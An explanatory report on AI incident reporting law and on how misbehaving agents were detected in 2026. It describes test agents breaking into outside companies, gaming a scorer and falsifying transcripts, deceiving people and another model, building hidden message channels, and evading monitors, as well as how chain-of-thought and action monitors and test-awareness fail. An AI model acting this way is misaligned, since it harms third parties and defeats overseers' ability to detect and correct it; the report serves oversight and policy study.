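Days are counted from the agent's action, which is discovered on day 21. In the EU, the report would go to the AI Office. In California, it would go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York, according to the law firm Davis Polk, to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

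California would require a report about an agent that concealed its work from its developer, if the risk was great enough, but might not require one about an agent that openly broke into another company. The EU's code would probably do the reverse. An agent that did both would be reportable in both places. An agent that quietly accumulated servers on an account it already managed might not be reportable anywhere, although this may be more worrying if the servers let it keep running after its task ended.

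Other laws may apply to the company whose servers the agent entered. If the servers held personal data, for example, EU law may require that company to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The authority would learn about the break-in, but might not learn that an AI agent did it.

None of the reporting duties in the table falls on an ordinary business customer. If such a customer discovers the incident first, the developer's deadline may never start unless the customer tells the developer.

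### US federal law and China's rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of SB 53. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The administration would prefer a single federal law to what the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls a patchwork of state laws. Congress has been considering at least two approaches. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a leaked bill from Anthropic would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to revise that wording.

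California and New York have prepared for a federal law. Both can accept reports made under suitable federal rules in place of the ones state law requires, so developers would not have to report the same incident several times.

Even without an AI law, federal agencies can compel companies to disclose information. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

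The FTC can subpoena internal emails and incident reviews that would never reach a regulator under SB 53, and it does not have to show that an incident meets California's thresholds. But it opened this inquiry after the summer's incidents had made news, to establish whether companies misled or mistreated consumers. Such an inquiry is good for finding out what a company knew, but poorly suited to detecting an agent while it is still acquiring access.

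China had reporting requirements before any American state did. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to act against illegal content and against users who break the law with their services, and to report both to the authorities. Officials can inspect providers, which must explain their training data and algorithms and give the inspectors technical help.

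These measures mainly concern content and misuse. They cover services offered to the public in China, so they exclude agents that a developer uses only internally. Since November 2025, separate rules have required network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. Operators could have to report a break-in by an AI agent if it did enough damage. China may soon go further. In November 2026, ifeng reported that the country's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for a system's whole life cycle.

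### What the testing institutes may do after release

AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing institutes, have more technical expertise than most regulators, but their governments set them up to work with developers by agreement. A developer may give them access to a model before release, sometimes with weaker safeguards or more of its reasoning visible.

After release, the institutes can test the public version much as any customer could, publish what they find and warn other parts of government. They have no general right to see customers' transcripts or a developer's internal logs and monitoring alerts. If a model behaves well in their tests but gives itself extra access in a bank's systems six months later, they will probably hear about it from the developer, the bank or the press.

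The Commission, by contrast, can require access to a model already on the market and fine a developer that refuses. But it too would test the model rather than read records of its use.

### Employees who report problems

Regulators see so little directly that they depend heavily on people inside the companies. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken another provision of SB 53. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

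Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director whom a report accuses.

The California Legislature limited the definition of covered employees to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who reviews flagged transcripts would probably qualify, but an engineer on another team who noticed an agent creating servers might not, and an outside contractor would not. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report legal violations, but an agent's overstepping may not be one.

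The EU offers broader protection in some respects. Its whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act and covers contractors as well as employees. The AI Office has a confidential tool for people who work with AI developers, a complaint form for the public, and a channel for companies that build products on others' models. But the directive takes effect through EU countries' national laws, so it may do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose employer retaliates there.

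Whistleblowers can reveal that a company knew about an incident and kept quiet, or that its monitoring covers less than it claims, but they can't reveal an incident that nobody at the company has noticed.

### Public incident databases

Incident databases collect cases that companies and regulators might otherwise treat separately. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that draws on news coverage and has developed a common format for incident reports. The European Commission wants its own reporting for high-risk systems to align with both the monitor and the format. METR's catalogue of agents acting against their users' intentions is narrower and more useful for studying power-seeking. Informal efforts include Bot Mutiny's tracker of incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

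Developers also publish cases themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. This process can reveal cases well below the legal thresholds, but it is voluntary and OpenAI decides which cases qualify.

None of these sources can give a reliable rate of agent misbehaviour. An increase in recorded incidents could mean that agents are misbehaving more, that more people are using them, or that journalists are paying more attention. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of sessions and the share that were monitored, and databases rarely include either. News-based databases are also more likely to include incidents with a victim outside the company than those the company can resolve privately.

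California's reports will add little public detail at first. SB 53 exempts individual incident reports from public records requests, partly because they could reveal security weaknesses. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary, but if only two or three companies report, it may have to be very general to avoid identifying them. The office can share the full reports with the federal government and state agencies, so other officials could compare cases.

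### Should regulators see usage data?

The best argument for giving regulators access is that they currently rely on developers to assess themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about things like test results and computing use. Verification could also catch honest mistakes. For eleven months, Anthropic wrongly believed that its filters covered its contractors, and an outside inspector who asked to see recent alerts from the platforms those contractors used might have found the fault much sooner.

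If an attacker or a rogue agent uses several companies' models, a regulator could combine the evidence from each company. The companies could share warnings voluntarily, but they may hesitate to tell competitors about their customers or their own failures.

The main objection to giving a government continuous access is privacy. People discuss their health, legal problems and politics with chatbots, and agents handle confidential business files. Many customers already dislike the developer keeping this material for 30 days. Continuous government access would be much more intrusive, and in some countries dangerous for the people involved. It would also attract hackers, and could push the users with most to hide towards open-weight models on private machines.

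Regulators would also have too many transcripts to read by hand. The first pass of Anthropic's search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million. If all 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit each read 100 a day, they would need about ten years of working days to finish. A regulator would have to use AI to do the reading, as Anthropic did, and would then face the same questions about its monitor's reliability.

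These objections are strong against giving regulators a continuous feed of everyone's conversations, but much weaker against giving them records of a suspected incident, or figures on how much traffic a developer monitors and how many alerts its staff review. The Commission can probably demand much of this already under Article 91, although it would have to know what to ask for. Regulators could also test a developer's monitors with their own synthetic attacks, without reading any customer's data.

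## Who noticed the incidents that have already happened?

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into real companies' systems, tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and sent a false tip to a police website. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had been catching milder misbehaviour for months, but no monitor of that kind raised the first alarm in any of the break-ins. People learned of the break-ins from victims, ordinary security alerts and later searches of old transcripts.

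### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its released models have. The agents should have had no access to the internet or to each other. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

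According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began in May. An agent in training couldn't complete a spreadsheet task without the internet, so it tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplies software packages. It failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same server asking others to upload a file it needed. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board.

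OpenAI had several chances to stop this before the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | A security tool flagged network activity; responders traced it to the test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
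| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the administrator access and took the server offline |
| 7–8 July | Found a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet | OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing at the time |
| 19 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own research systems | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

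The early failures were mostly in recognising what the alerts meant. Responders knew about the message board in June, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response still did not see its significance in early July. The company concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrative access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

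Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach of its systems. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI, and that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. It did not know who was responsible when it reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

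OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

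Hugging Face detected the intrusion within about five days of its start, while OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was contained. OpenAI would probably have found the connection even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, because the stolen credentials were in the files. But separate activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert that led to those files, six days after the attack had ended.

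OpenAI argues that the guardrails it uses for released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it wasn't using them in this test. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The warnings in May and June will probably matter to that claim.

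### What METR found in the transcripts

OpenAI invited outsiders to study why the agents had done this. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

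Many of these agents had impossible tasks. In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret piece of data as proof, but some flaws could not be exploited. So the agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had a universal cheat within four hours.

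But the agents didn't trust their cheat. They believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the data, so they looked for ways to fool that check as well. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the agents could have passed with the cheat they already had.

Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks. Some also risked their own scores by running experiments so others could learn from the results. That is hard to explain if each agent cared only about passing its own test, although the group's shared aim was still to cheat on the test.

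The agents also researched how to alter their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but investigators and monitors depend on the same records.

METR's report can't establish who noticed what and when. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response, so the timeline above is based on the two companies' accounts. There was so much material that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the report says so.

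### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test transcripts, and within a day it found three break-ins, the earliest from April. It notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

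Irregular had built all the tests. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that this was wrong.

In one test, Irregular gave a fictional target the same name as a real company. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company in four runs, stealing credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

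In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by luck.

In the third case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour. This was the fastest detection of any of these incidents, but it did not lead anyone to the agent. Anthropic learned where the package came from only by reading its own transcripts.

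In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September and has given METR access to transcripts and staff so it can independently investigate all four cases.

OpenAI's agents were probably easier to notice because there were so many of them. They crashed a server and set off several alerts. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent using mostly simple techniques, and little distinguished it from the many other attacks that companies face on the open internet. Searching the developer's transcripts was the most reliable way to find these cases.

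### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the cases, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam filter prevented the harm, but it did not alert anyone that an AI system had submitted the tip. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the police's complaint that Anthropic took months to inform them.

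Anthropic published its report two days after notifying the police. It also describes other incidents, which it considers much less serious than the break-ins, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some involved federal, state and local agency websites, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

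The false tip barely counts as power-seeking, because the form gave Claude no lasting access or resources. But it shows how long a real organisation can go without knowing that an agent has deceived it, since a submitted form, unlike a break-in, leaves no damage to investigate.

### The incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute

AISI had a serious incident of its own within days of OpenAI's disclosure. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, deliberately giving them internet access and turning off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

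In the worst incident, between 25 and 28 July, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers (the volunteers who approve changes) and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

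AISI's security team noticed the incident on the morning of 28 July, after an alert about data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. At least one person outside AISI had almost certainly become suspicious before AISI contained the agent, and probably before the alert, because the agent reacted to the public challenge while it was still running. But that person could not have known that the suspicious contributor was a government institute's test agent.

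AISI acknowledges that general security monitoring caught the agent after the fact, and that a monitor watching the test as it ran, which it is now introducing, could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. AISI made its public statement on 4 August, a week after the alert (MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026). By then it had notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted others affected. It also began checking its old transcripts, close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

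A security alert also exposed a separate attempt by a model to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI had accidentally set the model an impossible challenge, and the model tried to get in by running code on an outside service. It did no damage and obtained no information, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

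### Cases from ordinary use

Outside tests, the person who notices is usually the user or the target, because the agent does something they can see.

In one case, an AI agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. Shambaugh documented the episode on his own blog, and the agent's owner later shared its instructions, which had not explicitly told it to behave this way. No company needed to search transcripts to find the incident, because the agent had made its attack public to put pressure on Shambaugh.

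A Claude Code user posted about a second case on X in February 2026, Common Dreams reports. Google's Gemini model had refused to transcribe a YouTube video, so Claude falsely told Gemini that the user had a hearing impairment, and Gemini complied. The user benefited from the deception and might easily have ignored it. Google could see the request in Gemini's records but had no reason to think the claim was false.

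### Collecting reports from users

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has tried to find such cases systematically. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts that mentioned AI, included a screenshot or a link to a conversation, and used words suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm. They looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as openly ignoring instructions, so their count covers much more than power-seeking.

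The researchers narrowed down five months of posts, from October 2025 to March 2026, in four steps:

1. The search returned 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, and 895 scored at least 5.
4. After the researchers merged reports of the same event and removed experiments, 698 incidents remained.

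Most of these incidents were minor or had only partial evidence. About three quarters scored exactly 5, which allows for some doubt about credibility. Only the matplotlib case scored 8, and none scored 9. The researchers found no catastrophic incident.

To check the model's scoring, the researchers compared it with two people's ratings of 52 posts. Agreement was 0.77 between the model and the human consensus, and 0.70 between the two people, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is encouraging, but the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas almost all of the 183,420 posts were false alarms. If the model wrongly gave 0.2% of them a score of 5 or more, that would be about 367 posts, or 41% of the 895. Screenshots can also be fake, although the researchers told the model to give anything doubtful a lower score.

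The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so greater interest in the subject doesn't fully explain the trend. Neither the study nor the incident databases have figures on how much people used agents, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour.

The centre has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, which had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by the time Eastern Eye (2026) reported on it. Software developers posted most of them. The observatory expects its figures to be too low, because it can count an incident only if a user notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X.

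Unlike the developers' own monitoring, this method needs no company's cooperation and can pick up incidents involving any model, including open-weight ones. It is also faster than most incident databases, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues criticise for sometimes taking months to add a case. But it is poorly suited to finding an agent that hides its actions well, since users can't post screenshots of actions they didn't see.

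### Comparing the cases

The delay in the table runs from the agent's action to the first time somebody recognised a problem, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Case | First to notice | Delay | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board | An OpenAI team | About two weeks | Getting help with blocked tasks |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Up to five days; nine days before OpenAI recognised its own agents | Learning how a test's scorer worked |
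| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts; PyPI had already removed the malicious package | Up to about three months; about an hour for PyPI | Completing a security exercise |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months | Completing a security exercise |
| False tip in Philadelphia | A spam filter blocked it; Anthropic identified its source | 81 days until police knew | Carrying out an example task |
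| Malicious code in AISI's test | Probably someone outside AISI who challenged the code; then AISI's security team | Up to three days | Solving a security challenge |
| Attempt on AISI's own systems | AISI, through a security alert | Not published | Solving an impossible challenge |
| Blog post about matplotlib's maintainer | The maintainer | Not published | Getting its code accepted |
| Claude's deception of Gemini | The user | Not published | Getting a video transcribed |

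Most of these cases come from tests or developers' internal use. All the break-ins happened in security tests that encouraged the agents to attack something, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way, or how quickly anyone would notice.

Second, the table can't include incidents that nobody has detected. The delays it lists are probably shorter than those for incidents in general, because cases that would take years to notice are still missing.

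### Did any agent want power for its own sake?

In each documented case, the agent appears to have sought access, information or influence to finish a task or get a good score. None of the cases shows an agent seeking power as an end in itself. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four cases, and AISI reached a similar view of its own incident. Impossible or badly designed tasks often contributed, although some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

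Several of the agents still did what Carlsmith's argument predicts, on a small scale. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package. The account required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It stopped trying to pay only when it found a free email service that didn't ask for one.

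The evidence about the models' motives is weaker than the evidence about their actions, because much of it comes from what the models wrote. One of the experiments that changed Anthropic's view of Mythos 5 compared what the model had written with what it did. Staff edited the transcript to make the internet look more obviously real, and the model usually attacked anyway, holding back only when the evidence that it was real was unambiguous. That experiment suggests recklessness and gives no sign of a hidden plan, but few of the other cases have been studied as carefully.

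Access gained for a task can also outlast the task. During the cleanup in July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its package server. On 19 July, agents built on a different research model and working on a separate test had found material the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

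## How reliable are the monitors, and what does a clean record show?

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that companies, outside organisations and governments already use language models to monitor AI agents during training, testing and deployment. But researchers don't yet know how reliable these monitors are, and UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes their limits as poorly understood. Reliability depends on both the monitor and the agent's "monitorability", which is how well overseers can tell from the evidence available to them what the agent is doing and whether that is what they intended.

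### What a monitor can read

If an agent adds its own login key while configuring a company's server, a monitor could look for evidence in four places, which UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* calls "oversight surfaces".

| Source of evidence | What it might reveal about the login key | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as commands and their results | The command that added the key | Harmful and harmless actions can look the same |
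| Chain of thought | Why the agent wanted the key | The agent may not write down its real reasons |
| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works | Signs that the model is deceiving someone | Reading them requires access to the model's internals, and most methods are immature |
| Messages between agents | A request for another agent to use the key | Agents may communicate where nobody keeps logs |

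Actions are the most important of these to monitor, because an agent has to act to gain access. In a summary of AISI's research, Taylor describes monitoring actions alone as the minimum for oversight, adequate where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Adding a login key often isn't obviously incriminating, because administrators do it every day.

Researchers can read a model's activations with a "linear probe", a simple classifier trained to detect a pattern associated with, for example, deception. A probe could in principle catch an agent that writes nothing suspicious. Developers have begun to use probes in some products, while more advanced methods are still experimental. A company that rents a closed model can't run a probe because it has no access to the activations.

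Many agents also keep notes between sessions. These notes are currently text, so an investigator can read them, but that could change if developers switch to agents that store memories as lists of numbers or keep learning by adjusting their own parameters.

### Are actions enough?

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that could see only what agents did. The researchers gave agents ordinary tasks in working computer environments, and secretly gave some of them a harmful second task. One agent, for example, had to add cloud storage and also create a hidden way in for an administrator. A program checked whether the harmful task had succeeded. The researchers then removed the secret instructions and the agents' reasoning from 7,500 transcripts, and the monitors rated how suspicious each one looked from 1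 to 10.

The monitors could distinguish harmful sessions from harmless ones to a meaningful degree, even though the researchers had developed them using only invented transcripts. Trying a range of simple prompts worked as well as much more elaborate tuning, and further tuning made the monitors fit the invented transcripts too closely.

This is encouraging, but the test was easier than real monitoring in some ways. The harmful tasks were blatant by design, and the agents were following instructions to do them. Storf and colleagues also left out the roughly 49% of runs in which an agent received a harmful task but failed at it, though a company would want its monitor to catch failed attempts too.

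*Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading a model's chain of thought worked better than reading its actions alone in practical settings, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. This is probably because today's models have to work through difficult problems in writing, so a complicated plan tends to leave a trace in the text. The reasoning can also expose a misleading output that a monitor reading only outputs could miss. When UK AISI tested models for sabotage, Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that misrepresented its reasoning.

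Storf and colleagues excluded the chain of thought because, they argue, it may not reflect how a model reached its decision, training can make it illegible, and future models may not write their reasoning down at all. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, had also warned that this evidence might be fragile, but recommended investing in it. These positions are compatible because written reasoning is better evidence while it remains usable, but a developer that relies on it still needs a monitor that works without it.

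Developers can make the chain of thought less reliable as evidence while trying to make a model safer. In "process supervision", they reward a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers. The model might then learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, whatever it goes on to do. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, accepts that process supervision might still be worthwhile. Using it would be reasonable if it made misbehaviour much rarer, but developers would have less help from the chain of thought in checking whether it had.

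### What the AI Security Institute found

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on a review of the research literature and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-governmental organisations. It concludes that existing methods largely work on today's systems. Taylor's own, less formal view is that people can usually catch models that deliberately do something bad, sometimes because the models admit it. Faults that a model is unaware of, such as a hidden trigger that someone trained into it, are usually much harder to catch.

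The report also identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. For example, models might reason less in text or get better at recognising tests. Taylor and colleagues rated how likely and severe each problem was, considering only the period before AI fully automates AI research. They expect current oversight to erode unless developers act, and they don't think the alternatives are ready to replace it.

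The experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text, and about whether monitoring and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm. If those measures were enough, developers could do without the chain of thought. Otherwise, they would need strong evidence before release that a model was trustworthy, and much of that evidence comes from tests that models are learning to recognise.

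Interviews can show what experts expect but not how quickly models are changing, so AISI tracked several of the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

The Chinese news site ifeng summarises the main results. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. In a simulated environment where a monitor read only their actions, they got past it more often than earlier models did. The monitor still caught nearly all attempts that required the most complex actions.

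These tests measure what models can do under particular conditions, often when told to do it. AISI has no figures for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. In the simulated environment, AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off, and the model still refused to take part in 64% of runs.

But the developers report a trend similar to the one AISI found. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in how well monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Neither company has an obvious reason to exaggerate this, so their reports make AISI's finding more credible.

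OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI considers these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

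AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning. Much dangerous power-seeking may be like this, since secretly keeping access to a company's systems for weeks would take planning, although copying a password might take almost none.

Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, points out that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. Together, these trends could make alert counts misleading. If an older model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 90% of the cases, they miss 10. If its successor misbehaves 50 times and monitors catch 45%, they miss about 27. The number caught falls from 90 to about 23, which looks like a great improvement, but the number missed almost triples.

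### When a model suspects a test

Developers test models before release partly to predict how they will behave afterwards. These predictions are less reliable when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model with this awareness and the ability to deceive could appear harmless in tests and then behave differently in use.

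ifeng reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as it would anywhere else. But in the worst case, a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated could have a large effect on the test's results.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real sessions but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 test runs, only 40 runs could reveal the problem. The chance that all 40 are clean is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If the model never suspected a test, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be less than one in 20,000.

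A model that is alert to testing may also mistake real people for part of a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real project. In these simulations, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

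A monitor or reviewer should therefore be wary of treating "this is only a simulation" as an innocent explanation for bad behaviour. Anthropic's investigators at first accepted that explanation in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Good behaviour in a test, however, may be partly due to the model being tested.

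Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use, or by looking for signs of suspicion in a model's activations in case it doesn't write them down. They can also alter those activations, a technique called "steering", and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Apollo Research argues that governments and outside testers need deeper access to models to do this kind of work.

Even a model that doesn't suspect it is being tested may later encounter a dangerous situation in deployment that nobody thought to test. UK AISI acknowledges that it tests only a limited number of scenarios, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

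### Why most alarms are false

Monitoring real use avoids the artificiality of tests, but dangerous sessions are presumably very rare, and even an accurate monitor has trouble with rare events. If 10 out of 10 million sessions are dangerous, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 9 dangerous sessions and about 10,000 others.

| | Dangerous sessions | Harmless sessions |
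|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 9,990,000 |
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 |

The monitor classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly, but only about one in 1,100 of its flags is correct. Anthropic's researchers were reading about 50 transcripts a week in April. At that rate, reviewing every flag would take nearly four years.

A developer could make the monitor stricter about what it flags. For half the flags to be right, it could flag only about nine harmless sessions, or roughly one in 1.1 million. But a stricter monitor usually misses more of the dangerous sessions.

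Adding a second filter involves the same trade-off. Anthropic's second filter reduced false alarms about 185-fold in one set of results, which would leave 54 here. People could read those in about a week. But if the filter also discarded two thirds of the real cases, only three of the original 10 would reach a person. That would be better than flagging nine if nobody would otherwise get through the 10,000 flags, but worse if people would read them all.

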